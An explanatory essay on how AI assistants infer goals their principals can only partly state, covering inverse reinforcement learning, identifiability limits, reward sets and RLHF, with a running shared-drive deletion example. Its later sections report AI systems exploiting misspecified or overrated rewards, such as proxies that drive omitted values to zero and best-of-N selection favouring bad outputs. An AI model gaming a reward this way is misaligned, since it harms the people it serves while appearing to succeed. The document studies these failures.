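# How AI systems should model people whose goals they can only partly know

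## What does it mean for a principal's goals to be only partly accessible?

An AI system that acts for someone needs some idea of what that person wants. Researchers call the person the principal, a term from economics, and the system the assistant, whether it is a household robot, a program or a chatbot built on a language model. A principal's goals are only partly accessible when the assistant can find out some of what matters to the principal but not all of it. This is usually the case. For example, an office manager who types one line into a chat window leaves out nearly everything they would object to.

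Most of the literature represents a goal as a utility function, *U*, which gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the principal prefers. (Researchers call it a reward function when it scores single steps.) If an action could have several outcomes, the assistant calculates its expected utility by multiplying each outcome's number by its probability and adding the results. The method doesn't require people to have such numbers in their heads. Researchers justify it with a set of theorems, the best known by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, which prove that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms of consistency chooses as if maximising expected utility. The theorems don't establish whether real people obey those axioms.

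An assistant has no direct access to *U*. It has words and actions to go on, and to get from those back to a goal it needs a human model: an assumption about how the principal's goals and beliefs produce what the principal says and does. The crudest human model has people always pick the best option open to them. A more forgiving one, very common in machine learning, treats people as Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose better options more often but not always. The probability of a choice *c* is then

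P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

where E[U(c)] is the expected utility of the choice and β measures how reliable the chooser is. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows without limit the person always picks the best option, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain. Take two options one unit of utility apart. With β = 1 the person takes the better one about 73% of the time, and with β = 3 about 95%. An assistant that uses this model can treat an odd choice as a slip.

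An AI's inferences about a person's goals depend on its model of how people behave. Suppose a manager has left a folder untouched for six years. If people generally clear out what they no longer need, the AI can infer that the folder must matter to somebody, but it can infer almost nothing if people rarely clear anything out.

### Where the problem came from

Much of the current framing came out of the University of California, Berkeley, where the computer scientist Stuart Russell attacked what he calls the standard model of AI: engineers define an objective, and the machine does whatever best achieves it. Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that once machines leave the laboratory, there is very little chance of anyone writing the objective down completely and correctly. His 2019 book *Human Compatible* put three principles in its place:

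1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

In the standard version of the theory, these principles assume that the human knows the utility function and the assistant has to learn it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) restates this version. People can be unsure of their own goals, so the assumption is stronger than it looks.

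*The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) treats a misaligned machine as a case of the principal-agent problem, which economists know from employers and employees. The employer wants the work done one way, but the employee has private information and interests of their own. In theory, a contract that fixed the employee's reward for every action in every circumstance would solve the problem, but nobody can write one. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) uses the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither party means it to require delivery after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, but it includes no such exception. Contracts have such gaps because people cannot think of every contingency, find it too costly to write them all down, or cannot describe them clearly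 enough to enforce. Reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

Unlike an employee, who needs a reason to care about the employer's aims, an AI system in principle has only the aims its designers give it. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that if a system is built around a stated goal that differs from its principal's true goal, its aims conflict with the principal's. Incomplete information about the principal's goals can therefore create a conflict of interest.

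Economists and philosophers still work with this framework. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) lists a principal's inability to fully articulate their preferences as a source of misalignment. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) uses the same framework to ask for whom a system is aligned and what is lost in aligning it. Those questions matter less in the following case, which has a single principal.

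### A request to free up space

A principal tells an assistant to "free up space on the shared drive." Old files take up most of the space. They may be junk (hypothesis A), a colleague may still need them (B), or they may be under a legal hold that the principal has never heard of (C). A legal hold is an instruction to preserve records that may serve as evidence in a lawsuit. The assistant has four options, and the table gives the utility of each one to the principal.

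| Action | A: the files are junk | B: someone needs them | C: unknown legal hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 | −100 | −100 |
| Compress | 6 | 5 | −80 |
| Ask, then act | 9 | 4 | −101 |
| Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Leaving the drive alone scores 0. Deleting junk scores 10 because it frees all the space and harms nobody. Deleting files that somebody needs, or that a court may demand, scores −100. Compression frees less space, so it scores 6 under A. It scores 5 under B because colleagues have to unpack the files before using them. Under C, compression scores −80 because it alters files that the hold requires to stay exactly as they are, though their contents survive.

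Asking subtracts 1 from the result for the interruption. Under A, the principal answers "junk" and the assistant deletes the files, so the result is 10 − 1 = 9. Under B, the principal says that a colleague needs the files, so the assistant compresses them and the result is 5 − 1 = 4. Under C, the principal doesn't know about the hold and also answers "junk", so the assistant deletes the files and the result is −100 − 1 = −101.

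An assistant that knew which column it was in would delete under A, compress under B and do nothing under C, so it would never ask. Asking can only be worthwhile when the assistant doesn't know the column. Under C, asking is the worst of the four actions, even though the principal answers in good faith.

### Five reasons a goal can be out of reach

In the simplest case, the principal has a goal and could state it, but the assistant has not observed it. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) describes a customer who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. The customer expects a credit-card payment at the end of the month, but the chatbot pays at once, empties the checking account and triggers overdraft fees. It could have prevented this by asking one question. When Sikes and Sreedharan gave four language models planning problems with hidden goals, none of the models asked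 a question unprompted. This is only weak evidence that models tend not to ask when they should, since the prompts told them to name the goals outright.

The choice between A and B on the shared drive is a gap of this sort. The assistant can ask, or check who opened the files last month. But even a willing principal can only convey so much. Hadfield-Menell said in an interview on the podcast AXRP that human cognition limits how much information people can provide at any given point about what they want a system to do.

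Other goals stay hidden however long the assistant watches. A man who eats crisps every night may value the pleasure above his health, or he may value his health more and give in every time. Watching him for a thousand more evenings wouldn't show which. If he says he ought to stop, he may mean it, or he may be saying what people expect to hear. Researchers call this a question of identifiability, meaning whether unlimited evidence of a given kind would single out the true utility function. Hadfield-Menell notes that a machine with unlimited data can learn how its environment works but cannot learn a goal from that data without further assumptions about how goals relate to behaviour. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, someone buys ten apples and then two oranges. A taste for apples explains the purchases, but so does a strange utility function that gives a value of one to exactly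 that sequence. Watching more shopping trips can't rule out functions like this, because one of them will fit any record, so the human model has to exclude them.

Sometimes the principal does not know the goal either. Hadfield-Menell imagines someone with a new coffee-making robot who does not yet know which coffee they like. A robot that assumes they already know will mistake their experiments for settled tastes. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants a personal essay about a hard lesson and dislikes the neutral tone of the first draft. When asked what tone they would prefer, the user can't say. They realize that they want a restrained but still personally revealing narrative only after reading one draft that is too intimate and another that is too distant.

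When people cannot yet name what they want, asking them helps little, and showing them options works better. When Kim and colleagues prompted a small Llama model to help simulated users discover their intents, it mainly asked questions the users could not answer, and its discovery score on a drawing task fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. The researchers designed the simulated users to be unable to name an intent before discovering it, so the experiment is better for illustrating this difficulty than for measuring how common it is.

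Goals can also be only partly accessible because people have not had time to spell out their preferences, even though they could in principle. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calls this "specification uncertainty".

The legal hold differs from the other cases because the principal lacks a fact, while their preferences are clear enough (nobody wants to destroy evidence). *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) gives a rule for such cases. The assistant should look up missing facts itself and ask the user only about preferences and choices. Under C, an assistant following this rule would check the records policy instead of asking the principal, but it would first have to suspect that there was something to look up.

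A person's goal can also be only partly accessible because it lies outside the options the assistant considers. Hadfield-Menell gives an everyday example. A coffee drinker usually orders high-calorie drinks but sometimes picks a lighter one to stay within a weekly calorie budget. The robot making the drinks has no budget in its model, so it treats the lighter orders as mistakes, "corrects" them, and ends up making only high-calorie drinks. More data doesn't help, because the robot treats each new piece of evidence for the budget as another mistake. Someone has to widen the set of possibilities, or the assistant has to notice that none of them fits well.

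Finally, there may be no fact about which option a person prefers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a person who must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. Even after thinking hard about it, the person may find neither option better, without finding them equally good. Philosophers call such preferences incomplete. An assistant can't discover how the person ranks the two options, because the person has no ranking.

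### Why more evidence helps in some cases only

Evidence rules out columns of the table. If the principal replies that a colleague opens the files every week, that rules out A, and an assistant whose only problem was that it hadn't observed the goal now knows what to do. This depends on one of the columns being true. In the emigration case none is, because each column ranks all the options by giving each a definite number, and the principal has no such ranking. She will still answer the assistant's questions, but Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person who has to choose between options she cannot compare will look irrational to the assistant, since she may choose differently on different days. An assistant that models her as Boltzmann-rational would take an even split between the two countries as a sign that they have almost equal utility, and each further answer would make it surer of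 a tie that doesn't exist.

Russell's case for uncertainty depends on a similar point. He writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that if no further evidence about the goal can arrive, the machine can average over the candidate objectives and treat the average as its goal. Suppose A and B are equally likely and nobody can reach the principal. Deleting then has an average value of −45 and compressing has 5.5, so the assistant compresses, just as it would if it were certain of those two values. Averaging fails when more evidence may arrive, because the assistant can then choose actions partly for what it will learn from them. Averaging makes sense as long as one of the candidates is the true goal, but none of them is for the would-be emigrant, so it is hard to see what the average would represent.

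Researchers disagree about how far people have settled goals for an assistant to find. Marklund and colleagues assume that a person with enough time could specify their own preferences, which implies that there is always a fact about what the person prefers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that people construct preferences out of reasons and values, and they cite experiments that found incomplete preferences in people. Kim and colleagues take a middle position. They model an intent as something latent that the user discovers, but concede that in practice users may build their intents entirely during the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence over what people end up wanting. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats the principal's preferences as something the interaction changes.

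An assistant usually cannot tell which of these situations it is in. A user might type "Not sure, something different" with a half-formed wish in mind or with no wish at all.

### Four ways to model a principal

The single-function model infers one utility function from the evidence and maximises it. An assistant that settles on A deletes the files.

A probabilistic model assigns a probability to each possible goal, such as 70% to A and 30% to B, and updates these figures when the principal answers. Much of the theory studies this model through assistance games, in which the human and the assistant share one reward function that only the human knows.

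The set model also keeps several utility functions but assigns no probabilities to them. Deleting is better than compressing under utility function A and worse under B, so an assistant with both in its set cannot rank the two actions. A set can represent gaps in the principal's own preferences as well as the assistant's lack of evidence.

An assistant can also help without representing any goals. The best-known proposal is to protect or increase the principal's empowerment, which *Constructive Alignment* describes as a measure of how strongly a person's actions influence the future states they can reach. On the shared drive, such an assistant would be slow to delete anything, because nobody can reopen a deleted file. It could do this without having to judge whether the files are junk.

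## Can a principal's goals be recovered from behaviour and statements?

The usual way to infer a principal's goals from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches somebody behave and works out which reward function would explain what they do. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, where a programmer supplies the reward function and the machine works out how to behave. Economists have done much the same as inverse reinforcement learning for decades under the name dynamic discrete choice, for example to estimate what workers value from the jobs they accept. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the standard versions of the two methods are the same statistical model.

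Suppose the assistant on the shared drive watches the principal deal with two folders from an old project. She can delete or compress each one, and she compresses both. The assistant initially considers column A (the files are junk, so deleting is worth 10 and compressing 6) and column B (someone needs them, so deleting is worth −100 and compressing 5) equally likely. It models her as Boltzmann-rational with β = 0.25, so she would compress a folder only 27% of the time under A and practically always under B. The assistant multiplies these likelihoods by the starting probabilities and rescales the results to add up to one, which puts A at 21% after the first folder. Repeating the update for the second folder lowers A to 7%.

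The answer depends heavily on β. A single compressed folder would bring A down to 2% if β = 1, but a thousand would leave it at 50% if β = 0.

People also choose actions for their later effects. In a longer task, the assistant therefore replaces an option's utility with its long-run value, Q(s, a), which is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s* plus the value of everything that follows. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The assistant proposes a reward function, computes Q from it, converts Q into choice probabilities and compares them with what the person did.

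### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

More than one reward function usually fits the principal's behaviour. The simplest is a reward of zero for everything. If nothing matters to the principal, every choice she makes is a best choice, so an assistant that assumes she always picks the best option can never rule out the zero reward. An assistant that uses the Boltzmann model can, given enough folders, because under that model somebody with no preferences would choose at random.

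An observer who doesn't know β also can't learn the scale of a Boltzmann-rational person's rewards. Doubling every reward makes the person more decisive, but halving β cancels the effect exactly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, regard this as harmless, since rescaling doesn't change which outcomes a person prefers.

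Potential-based shaping causes more trouble. Pick any function Φ that attaches a number to each state, and define a new reward:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ · E[Φ(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, and E averages over the states that might come next. The change subtracts the discounted potential of the next state from each action's reward, then adds that amount back on the following step. From any given starting state, the total reward for every course of action shifts by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change.

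If γ = 0.9 and Φ is 50 when the drive holds compressed files and 0 otherwise, the immediate reward for compressing in column B changes from 5 to 5 − 45 = −40. Each later month in which the files stay compressed adds 50 − 45 = 5, and these additions have a discounted total of 45. Compressing is therefore still worth 5 overall and leaving the drive alone is still worth 0, so a person would behave identically with either reward function.

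The difference matters once the environment changes. Suppose the company starts sending compressed files to a separate server instead of keeping them on the drive. An assistant that has learned the shaped reward still counts −40 for compressing but no longer expects the monthly rewards that offset this, so it doesn't compress the files, even though doing so would still gain the principal 5.

For a Boltzmann-rational person, two reward functions produce the same choice probabilities if and only if they differ by a shaping term. Kang restates this theorem, crediting it to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and to Cao and colleagues (2021). To narrow the reward function down this far, the observer has to know β, the discount factor and how the environment responds to actions. In a single choice with no future, the shaping term adds the same constant to every option, so the observer can calculate the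 differences in reward between options from the choice probabilities. If the principal deletes 73% of the time and compresses the other 27%, and β is 0.25, the reward for deleting is higher by ln(0.73/0.27)/0.25, or about 4 units.

Economists remove the remaining ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action, the anchor, in every state. In John Rust's model of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacement. The probabilities of a person's choices give the gaps in Q between the anchor and every other action. The anchor's known reward then fixes the level of Q, and subtracting the value of the future from Q leaves the reward. Kang calls this a normalisation rather than a restriction, because any preferences can satisfy it. That holds while the environment stays the same. If leaving the drive alone isn't really worth 0 in every state, fixing its reward at 0 recovers a shaped version of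 the true reward, and that version can fail when the company changes its servers.

Watching the person in a second environment is a better remedy, because a shaping term that cancels under one set of rules generally won't cancel under another. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work as showing that two sufficiently different environments can be enough.

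### Separating what people want from how they choose

All of these results take the human model as given. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens if the observer has to infer that too. They split a person into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward into a policy π, a rule for what the person does in every situation. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer has to find a planner and a reward such that p(R) = π. They assume the best case for the observer, who already knows the policy perfectly and would learn nothing from watching the person longer.

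Suppose the principal always compresses old project files, although she could also delete them or leave them alone. The table gives three explanations.

| Planner | Reward for deleting / compressing / leaving alone | What would serve her best |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest reward | −100 / 5 / 0 | Compress |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | 100 / −5 / 0 | Delete |
| Indifferent: compresses whatever the reward | 0 / 0 / 0 | Anything |

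A rational planner with column B's rewards compresses because 5 is the highest number. An anti-rational planner, which always picks the lowest number, also compresses if every sign is reversed, because −5 is then the lowest. The indifferent planner compresses by definition. These three explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so no observation can distinguish them, but an assistant that believed the anti-rational one would delete everything.

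The general theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner outputs the policy whatever the reward, which proves the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann also adapt a result from Everitt and colleagues to show that if every reward function remains possible, then whatever the assistant does, its loss could be at least half the worst loss any behaviour could cause. This applies even to leaving the drive alone. With only column B and its reverse as candidates, deleting and compressing can each fall 105 units short of the best action, and leaving the files alone can fall 100 short.

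Asking the principal doesn't solve this problem, because her answers are also behaviour. If she says "keep those files", a model that combines an anti-rational planner with a reversed reward also predicts those words. Armstrong and Mindermann reject the idea of letting people judge their own rationality, because such judgements shift with things as trivial as the order of the questions. In one experiment they cite, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational in a puzzle about gambles after Slovic and Tversky argued with them.

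### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour fails to recover their goals. They measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward.

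Any program that produces a planner and a reward can, with a few extra lines, produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the policy itself. "Ignore the reward and follow this policy" is only slightly longer than the policy, so it is among the shortest explanations. The same is true of an explanation that gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for everything else, which treats every mistake as a success.

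The true explanation probably needs a longer program, because it has to record which choices were mistakes and how large the mistakes were. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people's planners would have to include the size of the effect for each good. Reversing both the planner and the reward gives an explanation about as long as the true one, because it adds only two minus signs.

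Program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that somebody could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character. They therefore restrict the result to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. They only conjecture, with support from psychology, that the true explanation is longer than the degenerate ones. The result about the mirror image, which reverses the principal's goals, doesn't depend on that conjecture. The mirror image is also the most dangerous wrong answer, because an assistant that accepted it would work against its principal. The simplicity rule still fails if it counts a program's running time as well as its length.

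Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that no amount of observation could supply them. One example would be that people don't systematically choose what they like least. They treat the need for such assumptions as a case of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. People infer each other's goals every day and often agree about them, so they must share assumptions of this kind.

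Even an observer who could look inside a person's head would need assumptions to infer their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think from his confident manner that he will win. If an observer could read the algorithm in her head, a step that estimates the odds from the cards would suggest that she wants money, and one that estimates them from Bob's manner would suggest that she wants to flatter him. But the observer would still have to assume that a step labelled "card estimate" really does estimate the odds from the cards.

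### Which assumptions about error are enough?

The theorem allows any planner, but everyone who builds these systems assumes more about it. The Boltzmann model is one such normative assumption. A positive β rules out both the anti-rational planner and the one that ignores reward, and an observer who knows β can recover the reward up to shaping. But the model treats every mistake as random, and many human mistakes are systematic. An observer using the model would therefore conclude that the man who eats crisps every night values them above his health.

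Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, used a family of planners instead of one. Their planners can hold false beliefs and discount the future hyperbolically, which means multiplying the value of a reward *d* days away by 1/(1 + kd). With k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 today, so a person offered $100 today takes that instead. The same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, but switches on day 30. Some planners foresee this switch and others do not. The program starts with a probability for every combination of tastes, beliefs, discounting and noise, and updates all these probabilities together from the person's choices.

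Evans and colleagues tested their program on a simulated walker who can eat at a vegetarian café or a doughnut shop. A naive walker takes the shortest route to the café, which passes the doughnut shop, and gives in. A walker who foresees the temptation takes a longer route to avoid it. The program was given three episodes, in which the walker ate doughnuts twice and reached the café once, by the longer route. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred that the walker preferred doughnuts. Their model, which included it, put the probability that the walker preferred the café at 0.59, largely because of the detour. If the man who eats crisps walked a long way home to avoid the shop, that would likewise suggest that he values his health more than the crisps.

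The evidence that the program is right is thin. When 50 people saw the same episodes, 54% chose the café, give or take 7 points, a range that includes an even split. Agreement with human judges mainly shows that the program's normative assumptions match theirs. In another experiment, people didn't know whether the walker knew the map. They explained the routes by temptation less often than by plain taste or false beliefs, such as thinking the noodle shop was open.

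Some choices reveal much more than others about a person's goals. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, studied yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to quarantine a traveller. Nobody would quarantine a traveller whose perfectly accurate test came back negative, so that decision reveals nothing about how the person deciding weighs freedom against public health. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, people with different priorities will decide differently.

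Suppose the principal sees a folder on the shared drive that is junk with probability *q*, and that a colleague needs if it isn't junk. Compared with compressing, deleting gains 4 if the folder is junk and loses 105 if it isn't. She should delete when 4q > 105(1 − q), that is, when *q* is above about 96%. Laidlaw and Russell call this threshold *c*. An observer who sees her delete at 97% and compress at 95% has learned roughly how she weighs a lost file against wasted space. If she were always certain about every folder, she would behave exactly like a principal who minded lost files and wasted space equally, and Laidlaw and Russell prove that no number of observations would then reveal *c*.

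They also calculate that ln(2/δ)/(p·ε) decisions are enough for an observer to estimate *c* to within ε with probability 1 − δ, where *p* measures how often the person faces a case close to the threshold. If *q* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 370 decisions would be enough to estimate *c* to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. At that precision, an estimate of 96.3% would still leave the ratio of the two costs anywhere from about 20 to 1 to about 36 to 1.

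The method still works when the doctor makes some kinds of error. If a doctor uses only blood pressure and heart rate, but makes the best possible use of them, an observer who knows this can still recover *c* exactly. If the observer doesn't know which data the doctor ignores, recovery requires an extra technical condition and many more observations. It is not enough to assume only that the doctor is close to optimal, even with unlimited data. Laidlaw and Russell also assume that a right decision is always better than a wrong one, which rules out the reversed reward from the start. They further assume that the observer and the person both know the true probabilities, which fails under column C because the principal has never heard of the legal hold.

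Marklund and Van Roy (2024) deal with false beliefs of this sort in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, where people compare two short clips of a robot's behaviour and say which they prefer. In their example, the robot has to reach a treasure quickly, and one person prefers the clip in which it moves left, away from the treasure, because she wrongly believes that the grid wraps around. An assistant that assumes she knows the grid doesn't wrap will conclude that she likes the left-hand side for its own sake.

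Marklund and Van Roy instead score each clip as

r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T)

where *r* is the reward collected during the clip and V is what the person expects to follow from the state in which it stops. Her mistake about the grid then goes into V and leaves *r* alone. They prove that under two axioms, any *r* and V that fit all of her comparisons have an *r* that ranks complete futures as she does, however wrong V is.

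The first axiom is that some reward function represents her preferences over complete futures. The second is that she compares clips by imagining how each would continue, using a single model of the world in which nothing that happens in a clip has a permanent effect. Deleting the only copy of a file violates the condition that effects are not permanent. The theorem also assumes that she chooses well given her beliefs, so it allows for few errors other than false beliefs.

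### Keeping every reward that fits

Each of these methods allows some kinds of human error and excludes the rest, and it can go badly wrong when the real error is one of those excluded. Researchers can ask for less. A *feasible reward set* contains every reward function compatible with the evidence, and Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, compute one from several people who are all imperfect. Each person *k* comes with a declared bound εₖ on how far short of the best they fall. A reward function *r* stays in the set if, for every person *k*,

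(best possible total under r) − (person k's total under r) ≤ εₖ

Suppose a colleague compresses the old files, and the assistant assumes that her choice is within 10 units of the best option. Columns A and B both stay in the set. Under column A, compressing falls only 4 units short of deleting. The reverse of column B is ruled out, because compressing would fall 105 units short. The all-zero reward stays in under any bound. The method also has to set the scale of the rewards, since dividing the reversed rewards by 20 would cut the shortfall to about 5 and bring them within the bound. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues set the scale by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and to add up to one.

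Each new person can shrink the set of possible rewards but never enlarge it. The set can converge on the right rewards even if nobody behaves nearly optimally, as long as people's declared bounds are close to their actual shortfalls. In one experiment, 20 simulated people crossed a grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, and each person knew only one. The error was how far the truly optimal route fell short of the best route under the selected reward. It fell from 0.389 with one person to 0.043 with all 20. The error of a Boltzmann-style method stayed at around 0.55, because the method treated the shortcuts most people missed as places they didn't want to go.

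The result depends heavily on the bounds, which an observer rarely knows in practice. The observer may set them so tight that they exclude the truth, or so loose that they exclude very little. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them gradually while checking performance, which requires an independent way to judge performance.

Villin and colleagues also keep a region of plausible rewards. The region is wide in directions that the evidence has barely constrained, so they next request a demonstration in whichever environment would narrow it most. They report learning equally transferable rewards from up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods. Their guarantees assume a Boltzmann-rational expert with a known β, whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. The error grows in proportion to how far the expert falls short of that standard.

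An assistant with both A and B in its set still can't rank deleting against compressing. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues handle this by choosing the reward function in the set that best separates the people they observed from a policy known to be worse. Their assistant then maximises that single function.

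## What goes wrong when an AI settles on one inferred utility function?

Chatbot developers also pick one reward function out of the many that fit the evidence, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People mark which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. They then train the chatbot to produce responses that get high numbers. Some robots work in a similar way. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), for example, studies planning software that directly optimises a reward learned from human preferences.

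To get from comparisons to numbers, developers need a human model, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

Here r(a) is the score of response *a*. This is the Boltzmann-rational model for a choice between two options, with β absorbed into the scale of the scores. Developers choose the scores that make the recorded comparisons most probable.

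The formula assumes that each response has one fixed score, whoever judges it, and that all disagreement is random error. It also implies that the preference rates for two pairs can determine the rate for a third. If people prefer *a* to *b* 73% of the time and *b* to *c* 73% of the time, the formula predicts that they prefer *a* to *c* 88% of the time, but real people may not.

When developers train the chatbot against the reward model, they usually limit how much the probabilities of its responses can change. They measure the change by the KL divergence, which is zero if the probabilities stay the same and grows as they move further from their original values. A simpler way to optimise is best-of-N, where the chatbot writes N responses and the developers keep the one with the highest score. The usual formula for its KL divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which gives about 1.8 for the best of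 16 responses and about 8 for the best of 8,192.

### Acting on the most likely goal

Suppose that, given the evidence about the shared drive, column A (the files are junk) has a probability of 95% and column B (someone needs them) has a probability of 5%. An assistant that settles on A deletes the files and expects a payoff of 10. Over both columns, the expected payoff of deleting is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 4.5, compared with 5.95 for compressing and 8.75 for asking.

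The assistant correctly identifies the most likely goal, but it ignores the 5% chance that the goal is something else, and that case has the largest number in either column. Deleting is better than asking only if the probability of A is above about 99%. An assistant that doesn't keep track of its uncertainty can't check whether A is that likely.

### Leaving out something that matters

A single function can also fail because it omits part of what the principal cares about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by L attributes and assumes the principal wants more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point increasing one means reducing another. The principal gives a robot a proxy, a stand-in utility function that includes only J of the attributes (J < L). The robot then keeps changing the world to increase the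 proxy.

If the robot settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes, so the state wouldn't be final.

That result alone doesn't make the outcome bad, since the minimum might be tolerable. The main theorem adds two conditions under which optimising any fixed incomplete proxy eventually pushes the principal's utility below any given level. The first is that moving the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every utility level *u*, the feasible states with utility of at least *u* form a compact set.) This holds, for example, if the attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use, and the utility gained from each extra unit of resources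 used on an attribute steadily shrinks towards zero. The second condition is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content feed whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The designers include only ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

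Suppose the feed starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and the other two attributes at 7 each, a total of 16. As the system shifts resources evenly towards revenue and engagement, all four scores reach 5 and the total rises to 20. The proxy can still go up, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at 0. The total is then about 14.1, less than at the start. Choosing a different pair of attributes for the proxy doesn't prevent the eventual loss.

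The shared drive fits this model well because free space and files compete for the same disk. An assistant that maximises free space starts by deleting junk, which helps, but it has no reason to stop when the junk runs out.

The theorem assumes that the robot optimises indefinitely, so it doesn't establish how soon the losses begin. It also assumes that the proxy never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a principal who keeps revising the proxy can do better. At each step, she includes the attributes that currently give her the most utility per unit of resources. In the content feed, these are initially revenue and engagement, which each give 0.5 per unit, compared with about 0.07 for each of the other two. Near the starting point, any increase in this proxy is a real improvement, as long as the robot doesn't waste resources. Once all four scores reach 5, the attributes are equally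 valuable at the margin, and she has to stop the robot. This method works only if she checks on the robot often enough relative to how quickly it changes the world.

Another remedy is to have the robot keep every omitted attribute constant, but that is hard without knowing what was omitted. More evidence may not supply the missing attributes either, as with the coffee robot whose model had no calorie budget.

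In a later paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give conditions under which a sufficiently capable AI that pursues a fixed goal about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe. Simple or random behaviour is safe under the same conditions. They also note that most of the failures in earlier research were harmless and that developers could typically fix them by changing the objective.

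A proxy can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that passes through an intermediate state on the way to its real goal. Reaching the goal brings a large reward, but the agent then has to wait a long time before it can try again. If the proxy gives even a small reward for being in the intermediate state, the agent can get more reward per step by staying there, and it never goes on to the goal.

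### Optimising a learned reward too hard

Even a reward model that leaves nothing out will make errors, because it learns from limited data. Those errors matter more once a chatbot is trained to maximise the model's scores. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, a reward model can be accurate on average and still mislead, because optimisation concentrates on the responses the model overrates most.

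*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of this. A system produces a good output 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The bad output scores highest because a superficial feature raises its score. The reward model ranks the two common outputs correctly, so it looks reliable in ordinary use.

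If the system generates several outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, the average true quality rises from 0.74 with one output to 0.84 with four. With 20, it falls to 0.73, because the bad output appears in a third of the batches and always gets the highest score when it does. With 100, the average is 0.47.

In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the same rise and fall in language models. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its choices. The gold score first rose with the square root of the KL divergence as optimisation increased, then levelled off or fell.

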